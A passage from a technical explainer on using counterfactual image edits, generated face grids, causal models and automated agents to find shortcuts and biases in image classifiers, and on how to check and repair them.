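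Edit B can change both properties, but it must change them in a different proportion from edit A. If edit B were a weaker version of A, changing makeup by 0.4 and the mouth by 0.15 with a response of 0.05, its equation would be half of A's and add no information. Makeup might have an effect of 0.125 and the mouth none, or the mouth might have an effect of 0.33 and makeup none, and any mixture in between would fit equally well. Testing more faces would not help. Running one direction at several strengths therefore can't separate two properties that always change in the same proportion.

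If the edits change makeup and the mouth in nearly the same proportions, the separate effects can still be calculated, but the results are unreliable. Suppose edit B changed makeup by 0.7 and the mouth by 0.25, so that the classifier's response to it was 0.085. An error of 0.005 in that response would shift the estimated makeup effect by 0.15, three times its true size. With the original edit B, the same error would shift it by less than 0.01. It therefore helps to look for edits with very different side changes, for example by fitting makeup directions to differently balanced labels or taking them from different generators.

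### Unmeasured changes and interactions

The calculation divides the whole response between the properties in the equation, even if something else caused part of it. Suppose that edit B also thinned beards, which nobody rated, and that this caused 0.021 of the 0.035 response to edit B. The true effect of makeup would be 0.014 / 0.7 = 0.02, not 0.05. The error would carry over to the estimate for the mouth, whose true effect would be (0.10 − 0.016) / 0.3 = 0.28, not 0.20.

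A third edit can reveal some of these errors. If it changes makeup by 0.4 and mouth opening by −0.2, the estimates predict a response of 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02. A measured response of +0.05 would show that the equation leaves something out. But if every available edit thins beards in proportion to the makeup it adds, the predictions will all be correct even though the estimated "makeup" effect includes the effect of beards.

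Interactions are another problem. Lipstick might affect a smile classifier more when the mouth is open. Suppose the true response is

0.05 × makeup + 0.10 × mouth + 0.125 × makeup × mouth

where each term stands for the change in that property. Edit A still gives 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.10 and edit B still gives 0.035, so the calculation still assigns 0.06 to the mouth. Half of that actually comes from the combination. An edit that opens the mouth by 0.3 without adding makeup would reveal this, because it would produce a response of 0.03 instead of 0.06.

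### Grids of faces rated by people

Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to generate faces that varied in skin colour, hair length and perceived gender. For each of 1,000 random codes, they first moved the code to a point where their linear models gave a neutral value for all three attributes. They then moved it to eight new positions, one for each combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. They call each grid of eight faces a transect. Features that these moves don't change are the same in all eight faces, and each combination appears equally often across the full set.

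People then answered the same eight questions about every image as they had about the faces used to fit the directions. Online workers supplied the study's 520,000 ratings in about ten hours. The main analysis used 5,335 of the 8,000 faces in the grids.

The researchers tested two gender classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset built to be more balanced by race, gender and age. They did not test commercial systems because those can change without notice. But on the portraits of parliamentarians, both classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups, as commercial systems had in an earlier study.

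### Adjusting for what the raters saw

The edits did not always work as intended, so the researchers used covariate adjustment, which estimates the effect of one property while holding the other measured properties fixed. They turned the ratings into 17 yes-or-no variables, such as "beard" and "short hair". In its simplest form, the model is

e = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₇x₁₇ + noise

where e is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the raters' and 0 otherwise, and each x is 1 if the face has that property. This extends the two-edit calculation to thousands of images. The coefficient for short hair estimates how much more often the classifier would be wrong if the same faces had short hair.

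They used the logistic version because an error rate must be between 0 and 1. In this version, a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of an error, which would raise an error rate of 5% to about 9.5%.

Facial hair, perceived gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects on the errors, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. Women with short hair were misclassified more often than women with longer hair, but among women with the same hair length, changing skin colour made no consistent difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the portraits to the correlation between hair length and skin colour in those images.

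The portraits therefore suggest adding photographs of dark-skinned women to the training set, whereas the grids suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and teenagers.

The regression gives a causal effect only under three conditions, which the researchers state:

- The model has roughly the right shape.
- It includes every relevant property.
- It leaves out properties that are themselves consequences of the one being studied.

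They found evidence against the second condition after collecting the ratings. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, they would make unusually few mistakes on these faces, which could hide a real effect of skin colour. The finding that skin colour has no effect is therefore less secure than the finding that hair length has one.

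The result for men has a similar weakness. Hair length seemed to make little difference to errors on male faces, but lengthening a man's hair often added a beard too, which would have made him easier to classify. The regression can adjust for beards, because people rated them, but beards and makeup remained strongly correlated with perceived gender even in the grids. The data include few bearded women, so it is hard to separate the effect of a beard from that of a male appearance in the regression.

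Balakrishnan and colleagues also claim that their measurements describe the algorithm and hold for any population, but their own results limit this claim. If short hair causes errors on women but not on men, its average effect depends on the proportion of women in the test set. Testers can avoid this by reporting the effect separately for each group.

### Extending the method to face recognition

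A face-recognition system decides whether two pictures show the same person. This is hard to test with generated faces because there is no real person to check against. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) instead used human judgments of whether two faces matched.

The researchers chose 100 generated faces from 1,000 for realism and variety, and edited each into six versions, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of the resulting 600 invented people, which produced 10,200 images. From these they formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Nine people judged each pair. To decide whether a pair counted as the same person, the researchers dropped the two highest and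 two lowest answers and averaged the other five. Including ratings of single images, the study used 555,000 human answers.

All three publicly available models tested made the fewest errors on White faces. When the pose varied, one model was significantly worse on Black women than on other groups, and when age varied, all three were worst on Black men. Differences between men and women were less consistent. Changes in pose and expression affected the models more than changes in age and lighting.

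The generator could have caused these results. If it produced Black faces with less variety, two different Black people would look more alike and a model would confuse them more often. The human judgments are evidence against this, because people found the pairs about equally similar or different in every group. But a difference that people overlook could still affect a model.

The race and gender directions are also based on weaker labels than in the earlier study, because Liang and colleagues had a classifier, not people, label the 100,000 faces used to find them. They did have people check the edited images. They acknowledge that their edits sometimes changed other attributes and that they could not ensure raters came from different parts of the world, which matters because people recognise faces from their own group more easily. Raters may also have relied on hairstyle, which often stayed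 nearly identical between two images of the same invented person, but removing the hair gave similar trends.

This study does not contradict the finding that skin colour had little effect on gender classifiers, because the task is different and an edit to apparent race can also change face shape.

### Which accompanying changes to keep

Some accompanying changes are consequences of the edited concept rather than mistakes. An edit that makes a face older, for example, will usually add grey hair. A tester could reasonably let hair colour change to measure the total effect of ageing, or hold it fixed to measure the direct effect, which excludes such consequences.

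Suppose ageing a face lowers a classifier's score by 0.12 when the hair turns grey and by 0.05 when its colour stays the same. If hair colour doesn't interact with the other changes, greying accounts for 0.07 of the drop. A company that wants to know how its classifier will treat customers as they age needs the total effect, 0.12. An engineer looking for the cause needs both numbers, which here are a reason to add photographs of people with grey hair to the training data.

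If the regression includes grey hair as a separate variable, that variable accounts for the classifier's response to grey hair, and the coefficient for age measures only the direct effect of age, excluding any effect through grey hair.

Makeup is a simpler case. Putting on makeup does not remove a beard, even though the two are correlated in CelebA, so a makeup edit should leave beards unchanged. The tester should keep only the changes that the concept causes.

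### Structural causal models

A structural causal model records such decisions explicitly. It consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from its causes and random noise. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) used one to edit CelebA photographs in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*. Their graph for age has arrows from "Young" to grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline, and from these to the image.

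To make someone older, their system takes three steps, which follow Pearl's definition of a counterfactual:

1. Abduction: encode the photograph and its attributes to get a code z, which should capture the details that the attributes do not determine.
2. Action: set "Young" to 0.
3. Prediction: use the equations to update grey hair, eyeglasses and hairline, then decode z with the new attributes.

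Dash and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CelebA's "Attractive" label. They compared its labels for each face's unedited reconstruction and edited version, and measured bias as the share of faces that changed from "not attractive" to "attractive" minus the share that changed the other way. Making young faces older gave −0.136, meaning that the share labelled "attractive" fell by 13.6 percentage points. Making older faces young gave +0.087.

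The researchers also ran edits with a simpler graph, in which no attribute affects another. Changing hair to brown gave a bias of 0.041, while changing it to brown and making the skin pale gave 0.164. For black hair, the figures were 0.018 and 0.158. The same two-edit calculation, subtracting the hair-only bias from the combined bias, leaves about 0.12 and 0.14 for pale skin. The result is approximate because they left out faces that already had the requested attributes, so the edits were not applied to exactly the same faces.

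The paper also states that a bias of zero makes a classifier counterfactually fair, meaning that changing a sensitive attribute would not change the output for a given person. This is true only if the bias is zero for each face separately. In the same experiment, brightening the images changed 19.2% of the labels but had a bias of −0.001, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

The method requires a correct causal graph, which Dash and colleagues say can be very difficult to obtain for faces. They left gender out because its links to visible features depend on social conventions, and they criticise an earlier graph by Kocaoglu and colleagues in which gender affects smiling. With that link in the graph, the generator would change the smile whenever it changed gender, so a smile classifier's response would result from the assumed link.

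Even if the causal graph is correct, its equations must still be estimated. Dash and colleagues estimated them from how often the attributes occur together in CelebA, where women tend to be younger than men. Some of the estimated effect of age on a receding hairline could therefore be an effect of gender. Two causal models can also make the same predictions for all observations and for the average results of every intervention, but different predictions about what a particular person would look like.

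People who tried to pick the edited image from a pair were right 50.15% of the time, no better than guessing. This shows that the edits looked realistic, but not that they made the right changes. The researchers describe the system as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

There is usually no photograph of the same person with only one property changed, so a tester can't check a counterfactual image directly. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) instead tests three properties that correct counterfactuals must have. Let F(x, a, a′) be the image produced by editing a photograph x with attributes a to have attributes a′.

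- Composition: requesting no change should return the original image. The error is the distance between x and F(x, a, a).
- Effectiveness: the edited image should have the requested attributes. The test compares a′ with the attributes that a separate classifier finds in F(x, a, a′).
- Reversibility: editing an image and then undoing the edit should restore it. The error is the distance between x and F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a). This assumes that only one counterfactual image is possible, which may not be true of real photographs.

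Composition is the reconstruction baseline measured on pixels instead of classifier scores. Monteiro and colleagues also apply the empty edit repeatedly to show how damage accumulates. For one VAE trained on coloured handwritten digits, the pixel error rose from 5.98 after one round to 17.36 after ten. A version that ignored the original image and drew a random digit of the right kind had an error of 19.04, so little of the original handwriting remained after ten rounds.

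The same digits show how correlations in the training data affect an edit. The researchers changed the digit and measured the error in its colour, which should have stayed the same. The results below are for another VAE and give errors as percentages of the colour scale. Resampling the training images makes the available combinations of digit and colour closer to equally common.

| Training images | Colour error without resampling | Colour error with resampling |
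|---|---|---|
| Colour unrelated to the digit | 1.3 | – |
| Each digit has its own narrow range of colours | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| The same, but 1% of digits have a random colour | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Giving 1% of the digits a random colour removed most of the error. Resampling helped much less when some combinations of digit and colour were missing, because it cannot create them. This suggests that even a few photographs of bearded people wearing makeup could help a face generator, although faces are much more complex than coloured digits.

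On CelebA-HQ faces, keeping fewer parts of the original photograph's code made smile edits more likely to succeed, but the result looked much less like the original person. When the model kept all 42 parts, the composition error was 3.7 and effectiveness was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it kept only eight, effectiveness rose to 0.93 and the composition error rose to 20.9.

Later work applies the same tests to newer models. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), for example, uses them on diffusion models. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter form of composition, in which making several edits one after another should give the same image as making them together.

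### What the tests cannot certify

A system that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility. Monteiro and colleagues tested such a system, and it failed only on effectiveness, with the requested digit appearing in 10.5% of images. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the tests can establish that one model is better than another only if it does better on all three.

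Effectiveness is also the hardest property to measure, because the classifier that checks the edit may have learned the same correlations as the generator. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their checking models on digits with correlated colours, digit accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7% and colour error rose from 1.4 to 6.3. The ranking of the generators barely changed, so a biased checking model may be good enough for choosing between them. It is less suitable for covariate adjustment, which depends on the size of each change.

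Two of the tests always pass when a probe adds a fixed direction d to a sampled code z. Adding nothing to z returns G(z), and so does adding d and then subtracting it, whatever d does to the face. The stricter form of composition also always passes, because the order of two additions makes no difference. These tests become informative only if the tester re-encodes the edited image before undoing the edit or making the next one.

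An edit can pass all three tests perfectly and still be incorrect. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites theorems that the three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. An edit that satisfies them is therefore consistent with some causal model, but not necessarily with the one that describes real faces. Suppose an edit removes a beard when it adds makeup and restores the beard when it removes the makeup. Requesting no change leaves the face alone, the makeup appears when requested, and undoing the edit brings back the original. If the list of attributes does not include beards, the edit passes every test, and the classifier's response to the missing beard is attributed to the makeup.

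## Testing the result against known shortcuts and real images

An edit can change a classifier's score through a difference that people can't see. Human raters would then report no unintended change, and classifiers for beards or hair length might miss it too. For stronger evidence, a tester can try the procedure on a classifier with a known shortcut and check the conclusions on real photographs.

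### Changes too faint to see

A face of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get its logit. Someone who knows the weights can shift every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that raises the logit. The total effect is

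49,152 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 1.9

which takes a smile score from 0.46 to 0.85. If the same tiny steps go up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the logit typically moves by only about 0.009.

The risk therefore depends on how the tester found the edit. Fitting a makeup direction to labels doesn't use the classifier's weights, so the direction is unlikely to match them by accident. A search that follows the classifier's gradient tends to find this kind of pattern, and a search over thousands of channels may select one that contains it by chance.

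*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* points out that such an image can meet the definition of a counterfactual. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) notes that imperceptible changes can push an image outside the classifier's training distribution, where the classifier is easily fooled.

Researchers have tried to exclude such patterns by using diffusion models, which tend to produce realistic pictures. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) guided the diffusion model with an additional classifier, trained to resist small perturbations, to keep the model from settling on trivial changes. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) computed an adversarial attack through a diffusion model so that the model would filter out high-frequency and unrealistic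 changes. When Bender and colleagues later ran the second method on CelebA photographs, it still flipped most predictions through faint, low-contrast changes.

One check is to train a second classifier from a different random start to imitate the first, then test whether the same edits flip its predictions. An edit that exploits the first network's particular weights will often fail on the second. On the benchmark of coloured squares, 84.3% of the flips that Bender and colleagues produced also occurred in the second classifier, compared with 32.7% for DiME, an older gradient-based search. An edit that passes may still be adversarial, because networks trained on the same pictures can share a weakness, and some adversarial patterns fool all of them.

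An easier check is to compress both pictures slightly before classifying them. If the response to makeup falls only from 0.11 to 0.10, a fragile pixel pattern is an unlikely cause. A fall to 0.01 is harder to interpret, because compression also removes eyelashes and skin texture, which the classifier might use in real photographs.

A generator can also produce a faint pattern without any search, such as a fine grid on the cheeks whenever it draws heavy makeup. The grid would bias the classifier's average response, as would any unintended change that recurs in every edit.

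### Steps outside the observed range

An edited code may also lie outside the range of codes from which the generator learned to produce images. Bender and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping each coefficient between its smallest and largest values in a set of validation images.

A single unusual photograph can set a limit, so the limits tend to widen as the validation set grows. The first and last percentiles would be more stable limits.

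Limiting each coefficient separately also does not guarantee that their combination is realistic. Suppose two coefficients each have a standard deviation of 1 and range from −3 to 3, with a correlation of 0.95. A photograph has the values (2, 2), and an edit lowers the first to its limit, giving (−3, 2). Both values are within their ranges, but the difference between them is now −5. In the data, that difference has a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so the edit puts it nearly 16 standard deviations from its average. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that they do not constrain the edited representation as a whole.

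### Ranking directions by their effect on the classifier

Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders, a method by Bender and colleagues, can search a dictionary of directions for those that affect a given classifier. In their tests on ImageNet photographs, the encoder is a frozen CLIP model. The dictionary is a published sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions, and it was not fitted to the classifiers under test. Each classifier is a single linear layer on the output of DINOv3, a different pretrained image network.

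The search takes five steps:

1. Encode each photograph and record its coefficient for every direction in the dictionary.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's margin, the score for one class minus the score for the other, from these coefficients. A penalty called the lasso sets most of the weights to zero. The directions with other weights are the candidates.
3. For each photograph and candidate, move the coefficient to the limit that should push the prediction towards the other class. Continue only if the formula predicts that the class will change.
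4. Decode the edited representation and run the real classifier on the picture.
5. If the class has changed, encode the new picture and check that the coefficient moved in the requested direction. If it did, count a verified flip.

For the test in step 3, let P be the formula's output for the photograph, with zero as the boundary between the classes, and let s be the change in P per unit of the coefficient. The coefficient has to change by −P / s to reach the boundary. For example, if P is +2 for "fireboat" and s is 0.5 for a water jet, the coefficient must fall by 4. If the lowest observed value is 0, the edit can cross the boundary when the coefficient starts at 5 but not when it starts at 3, in which case there is no reason to decode the picture.

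The ranking orders the candidates by their verified flips. Like StylEx, the search can find shortcuts that nobody suspected, because the edits can run without anyone choosing a concept. In step 2, however, the lasso often keeps only one of two strongly correlated directions and gives the other a weight of zero, so the real shortcut may never reach the decoder.

### A planted water jet

Bender and colleagues tested the ranking on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. Earlier research had found that a jet of water could act as a shortcut for fireboats. A classifier trained on all the training photographs was at least 99.6% accurate, which left almost nothing to repair, so the researchers strengthened the shortcut. They kept only the fireboat photographs in which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and the lifeboat photographs in which it was inactive, which left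 1,406 of the 2,080 training photographs. They did not filter the 520 validation and test photographs.

The water jet ranked first. The linear formula predicted 444 flips along that direction, but only 109 occurred when the real classifier processed the decoded pictures, and 92 of these passed the re-encoding check. A direction named "hertfordshire" had the second-most predicted flips (309) but only four verified ones. A tester relying on predictions alone would have considered it a major influence.

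The fall from 444 to 109 has at least two possible causes. The decoder may not have produced the requested change in the image, or the formula may have approximated the classifier poorly. Either would make a count of predicted flips unreliable.

If the coefficient moved at random after decoding, about half the flips would pass the re-encoding check. For the water jet, 84% passed.

This was a favourable test, because the researchers used the same dictionary entry to plant the shortcut and to find it. The result shows that the ranking can recover a shortcut that has its own direction in the dictionary. The ranking might miss a shortcut that has no such direction or that the dictionary splits among twenty weak ones.

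A test with synthetic pictures gave an even clearer result. Each picture contained several three-digit numbers, and the task was to detect 128, with 713 as the planted shortcut. The directions for 128 and 713 were the top two of about 1,000, and no other direction had a verified flip. However, the encoder had been trained to recognise the numbers, so each probably had a clear direction of its own.

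The researchers also ranked directions for a classifier of freight and passenger cars trained on unfiltered ImageNet photographs. The top three were "bin", rail tracks and graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, which supports the ranking. No one had previously reported the rail tracks, which had 40 verified flips.

### What a verified flip leaves open

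The re-encoding check tests only whether one coefficient moved in the right direction, not how much else changed. Many of the edits along the tracks direction recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails to it. In some, the train car disappeared, leaving an empty track that the classifier labelled "freight car". That is a mistake by the classifier, but it is not evidence that adding rails would change its answer if the car stayed the same.

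Bender and colleagues suggest that such edits are harder on ImageNet because the photographs form separate clusters of scenes. A face can change gradually into another face, but an edit between two kinds of train photograph may have to jump from one scene to another. They have not tested this explanation.

The names of directions in the dictionary, which an automatic tool assigned, can also be misleading. "Tracks" turned out to mean a central view along receding rails, not rails anywhere in the picture. "Bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the train car, which a classifier can legitimately use to tell freight cars from passenger cars. Someone who saw only the word "travelling" might have mistaken it for a shortcut and trained the classifier to ignore a useful feature.

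A tester should look at pictures from before and after the edit, including some where the prediction did not flip, because choosing only from successful flips can make a direction look more consistent than it is. For their hair-colour classifier, Bender and colleagues show every attempted edit of 16 randomly chosen faces. Most of the edits changed hair colour or sex as intended, even when the prediction stayed the same.

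This classifier relied about equally on both properties. An edit that changed only the hair left the person's sex as evidence for the original answer, so the prediction flipped about half the time. A classifier can therefore use a property even when editing that property doesn't flip the prediction, which is another reason to look at the change in the logit.

### Repairing the classifier with edited images

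If a diagnosis is right, teaching the classifier to ignore the shortcut should improve it on photographs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose removing the water jet from a photograph of a fireboat makes the classifier predict "lifeboat". The boat has not changed, so researchers add the edited picture to the training set with the label "fireboat". They would discard the picture if the edit had turned the boat into a lifeboat, because the new prediction would then be correct. After adding enough of these pictures, they continue training the classifier.

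Someone has to decide which directions are shortcuts. For the boats and trains, the paper's first author decided after looking at pictures from each direction. For the other two tasks below, the researchers instead used a classifier trained without the shortcut.

They then measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, such as fireboats without a jet, and averaged the groups with equal weight. This prevents a classifier from scoring well just by relying on the jets that most fireboats have. The last column shows how much of the gap to 100% accuracy the repair closed.

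| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic numbers | 74% | 87% | 48.7% |
| Crocodiles and lizards (NICO++) | 57% | 64% | 16.3% |
| Freight and passenger cars | 96.4% | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Fireboats and lifeboats | 95.5% | 98.1% | 58.4% |

The results in the last three rows come from real photographs, so the improvement does not depend on how the generator renders test images. On NICO++, where the shortcut was the animal's surroundings, the repaired classifier was still only 14 percentage points better than guessing.

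The fireboat result is the most informative because accuracy improved mainly on photographs without a jet, as expected if the classifier had depended on jets. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on those photographs and from 98.8% to 99.3% on photographs with a jet. The repair removed about 71% of the errors in the first group and 42% in the second. The second figure is uncertain because, with 520 photographs in the validation and test sets combined, half a percentage point is fewer than three photographs.

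The result for trains is much weaker. Among photographs with tracks, the original classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Correcting the first mistake would raise the four-group average by 0.9 percentage points, and correcting the second by 1.5. The improvement was 0.8 points, so it could have come from a single photograph, with a slight loss elsewhere.

### Comparison with a slower search

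Edits along dictionary directions do not always produce the best repair. The table compares how much of the accuracy gap was closed by Bender and colleagues' method and by SCE, the strongest gradient-based search they tested. In the tissue task, the classifier must detect tumours, and the shortcut is the hospital that supplied the sample. In this comparison, both methods started from known tasks and shortcuts instead of ranking a large dictionary.

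| Task | Dictionary edits | SCE |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | 77.0% (4 runs) | 90.6% (4 runs) |
| Blond hair | 35.5% (4 runs) | 23.4% (1 run) |
| Tumours in tissue | 35.0% (4 runs) | 22.2% (1 run) |

SCE was better on the squares, where the relevant feature and the shortcut were in different parts of the picture. It also flipped more of the blond-hair predictions in a way that carried over to the second classifier, which imitates the first (96.5% compared with 58.9%). The researchers attribute part of this to masks and textures that no longer looked like parts of a face but affected both classifiers.

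They ran SCE only once on the real images because each run took days of computing time. A single run can be far from the average. A simpler diffusion autoencoder closed 12.5% of the gap on the tissue task on average, with a standard deviation of 22.2 points over four runs. The 12.8-point lead of dictionary edits over SCE on that task is therefore weak evidence that dictionary edits are better. For dictionary edits, the standard deviation was 10.0 points on the tissue task but only 2.3 on blond hair.

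The lead on blond hair also depended on judging each edited picture separately. In one run, making a single decision for each direction instead lowered the share of the gap closed from 32.7% to 20.9%, slightly below the result for SCE. On the squares, a single decision for each direction worked just as well as separate judgments.

### Why a successful repair is not proof

If a repair improves accuracy on photographs without the shortcut, the improvement supports the diagnosis, because an unrelated edit would be less likely to produce it. But retraining on edited images can also improve accuracy for other reasons.

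On the coloured squares, the imitating classifier confirmed DiME's flips for only 8.0% of the images, yet retraining on DiME's edited images closed 69.1% of the accuracy gap. A few useful examples may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple task, even if most of the edits explain its behaviour badly. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this but still treat repair as their most important measure.

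Unintended changes are another problem. If an edit removes the water jet and also makes the sea calmer, training on the new pictures leads the classifier to ignore both. Better accuracy would then not show which one the classifier had depended on. In the fireboat test, the researchers also marked "hertfordshire" and a spray resembling fireworks as shortcuts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the water jet alone.

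A useful control would be to retrain a copy of the classifier on the same number of pictures, edited along a direction the classifier appears to ignore. The control should use the same editor, the same number of training steps and correct labels. If accuracy without jets also rose by nearly five points, the extra training would explain the gain better than the removal of jets. Repeating both retraining runs with several random starts would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

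A diagnosis can be correct even if a repair based on it fails. Bender and colleagues removed the shortcut's direction from the representation and retrained a linear classifier on what was left. For blond hair, this closed 22.6% of the gap, while retraining the same classifier on edited images closed 70.6%. They explain that a large pretrained network stores one concept in several overlapping directions, so removing one leaves much of the information in place.

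### An agent tested on known dependencies

A language model can also propose shortcuts and design the tests. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can use a classifier, an image generator and an instruction-based image editor. The agent writes short programs to create or edit images, reads the classifier's scores, and revises its hypotheses. For example, it might conclude that a suit detector responds more strongly when the wearer is a man.

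The system then tests that conclusion on new pictures. Another copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high and ten of pictures that should score low. If the average scores of the two sets of resulting pictures are too close, the agent receives the results and starts another round. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, out of a maximum of ten.

To find out whether the conclusions were correct, the researchers built 130 object detectors with known dependencies of 18 types, including colour, material, setting, age and gender. Each combines an ordinary object detector with a second model that checks for the chosen attribute. Li and colleagues calculate the final score as follows:

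- If the object is missing, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
- If the object and the attribute are both present, the score is that of the object detector.
- If only the object is present, the detector's score is multiplied by 1 − α.

With α = 0.9, a bird detector that depends on beaches would lower the score for a bird in a forest from 0.80 to 0.08. With α = 0.5, the score would be 0.40.

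This design lets the researchers control the strength of the dependence, whereas filtering the training data only makes a classifier more likely to learn it. But an added rule is simpler than most shortcuts that a network learns. The rule also relies on the second model's accuracy. If that model classifies a sandy desert as a beach, the detector's real dependence differs from the one described.

The main measure was how often a conclusion correctly predicted whether a new picture would score high or low. Accuracy rose with more rounds and exceeded that of three simpler methods, including ten separate agents that did not revise their conclusions. A language model also judged which of two descriptions was closer to the planted dependence. When the dependence was strong, it chose the revising agent's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the competing method, a modest advantage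 over the 50% that would mean no preference.

The agent had more difficulty identifying two causes. It identified both in four of five detectors that required two attributes together, but in only one of five that responded to either. Ten detectors are too few to establish much, since the 95% Wilson intervals are roughly 38% to 96% and 4% to 62%. In one failure, a bench detector responded to wooden benches or to beaches, but the agent concluded that it preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". That description fits many wooden benches but does not name either cause.

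Predictive accuracy has the same weakness. If generated park benches are usually wooden, the agent's description can predict the scores well and still be wrong about the cause. Pictures with and without an attribute are generated separately, so they can differ in much more than that attribute. Editing one picture would therefore be a better test.

Biases in the image generator also affect the search. When prompted for a person wearing a tie, it nearly always produced a man. Li and colleagues tested the agent on a tie detector with a planted preference for men, varying the share of men in the images it used. The agent found the preference at every share they tried, but needed more rounds when most of the images showed men. It also did worse on dependencies that reverse common associations, such as a tie detector with a preference for women. The researchers suggest that the language model's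 learned associations may be responsible. A tester could use the agent to suggest concepts, then build a controlled edit for each one.

### Returning to photographs

Li and colleagues also checked some of the agent's conclusions on real photographs. They tested CLIP on matching pictures to phrases and YOLOv8, an object detector, on street scenes. One conclusion was that crosswalks help YOLOv8 detect pedestrians. For each conclusion, the researchers collected photographs with and without the suspected attribute.

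| Object or person | Generated images, attribute present and absent | Photographs, attribute present and absent |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| Cyclist (YOLOv8) | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

The average score was higher with the attribute in every row, but the difference changed considerably. It shrank from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses and grew from 0.03 to 0.15 for cyclists. The generated images would therefore have been a poor guide to how strongly each attribute affects these systems in use.

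The photographs do not isolate the attribute either. Pedestrians on a crosswalk may be closer to the camera, better lit or less hidden by parked cars than pedestrians elsewhere. Any of these differences could make them easier to detect, even if the painted stripes have no effect on the detector.

Matched photographs give a better comparison. To check the makeup result, a tester could photograph each of 50 people with and without makeup, using the same camera, lighting and pose. If the change in each person's smile score had a standard deviation of 0.15 across the group, the average change would have a margin of error of about 0.04. A rise of 0.11 would then be clearly different from zero. Two more photographs of each person, both without makeup, would show how much the score changes between ordinary shots.

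The tester could also encode each photograph without makeup, add makeup with the latent edit, and compare the edit's effect on the score with real makeup's effect. If real makeup raised the score by 0.03 and the edit raised it by 0.11, the edit would exaggerate the effect, perhaps because it also changed the mouth or added more makeup than the people wore. Raters could compare the amount of makeup in both sets to help distinguish these explanations.

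Even these pairs can be confounded. People may smile slightly more after having their makeup done, or tie back their hair to have it applied. Photographing everyone without makeup first would also mix the effect of makeup with that of growing tired or more relaxed. Reversing the order for a randomly chosen half of the people would help, although removing makeup can leave the skin red. The tester should have raters check the mouth and hair in these photographs too.

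Before-and-after pairs found online are less reliable, because advertisements often show the "after" picture with better lighting and a broader smile. Matching different people by age, pose and hair length avoids that problem, but the people still differ in ways nobody recorded. Some edits, such as changing a person's age, have no close equivalent in photographs. Two portraits of one person taken 30 years apart probably also differ in camera, clothing and hairstyle.
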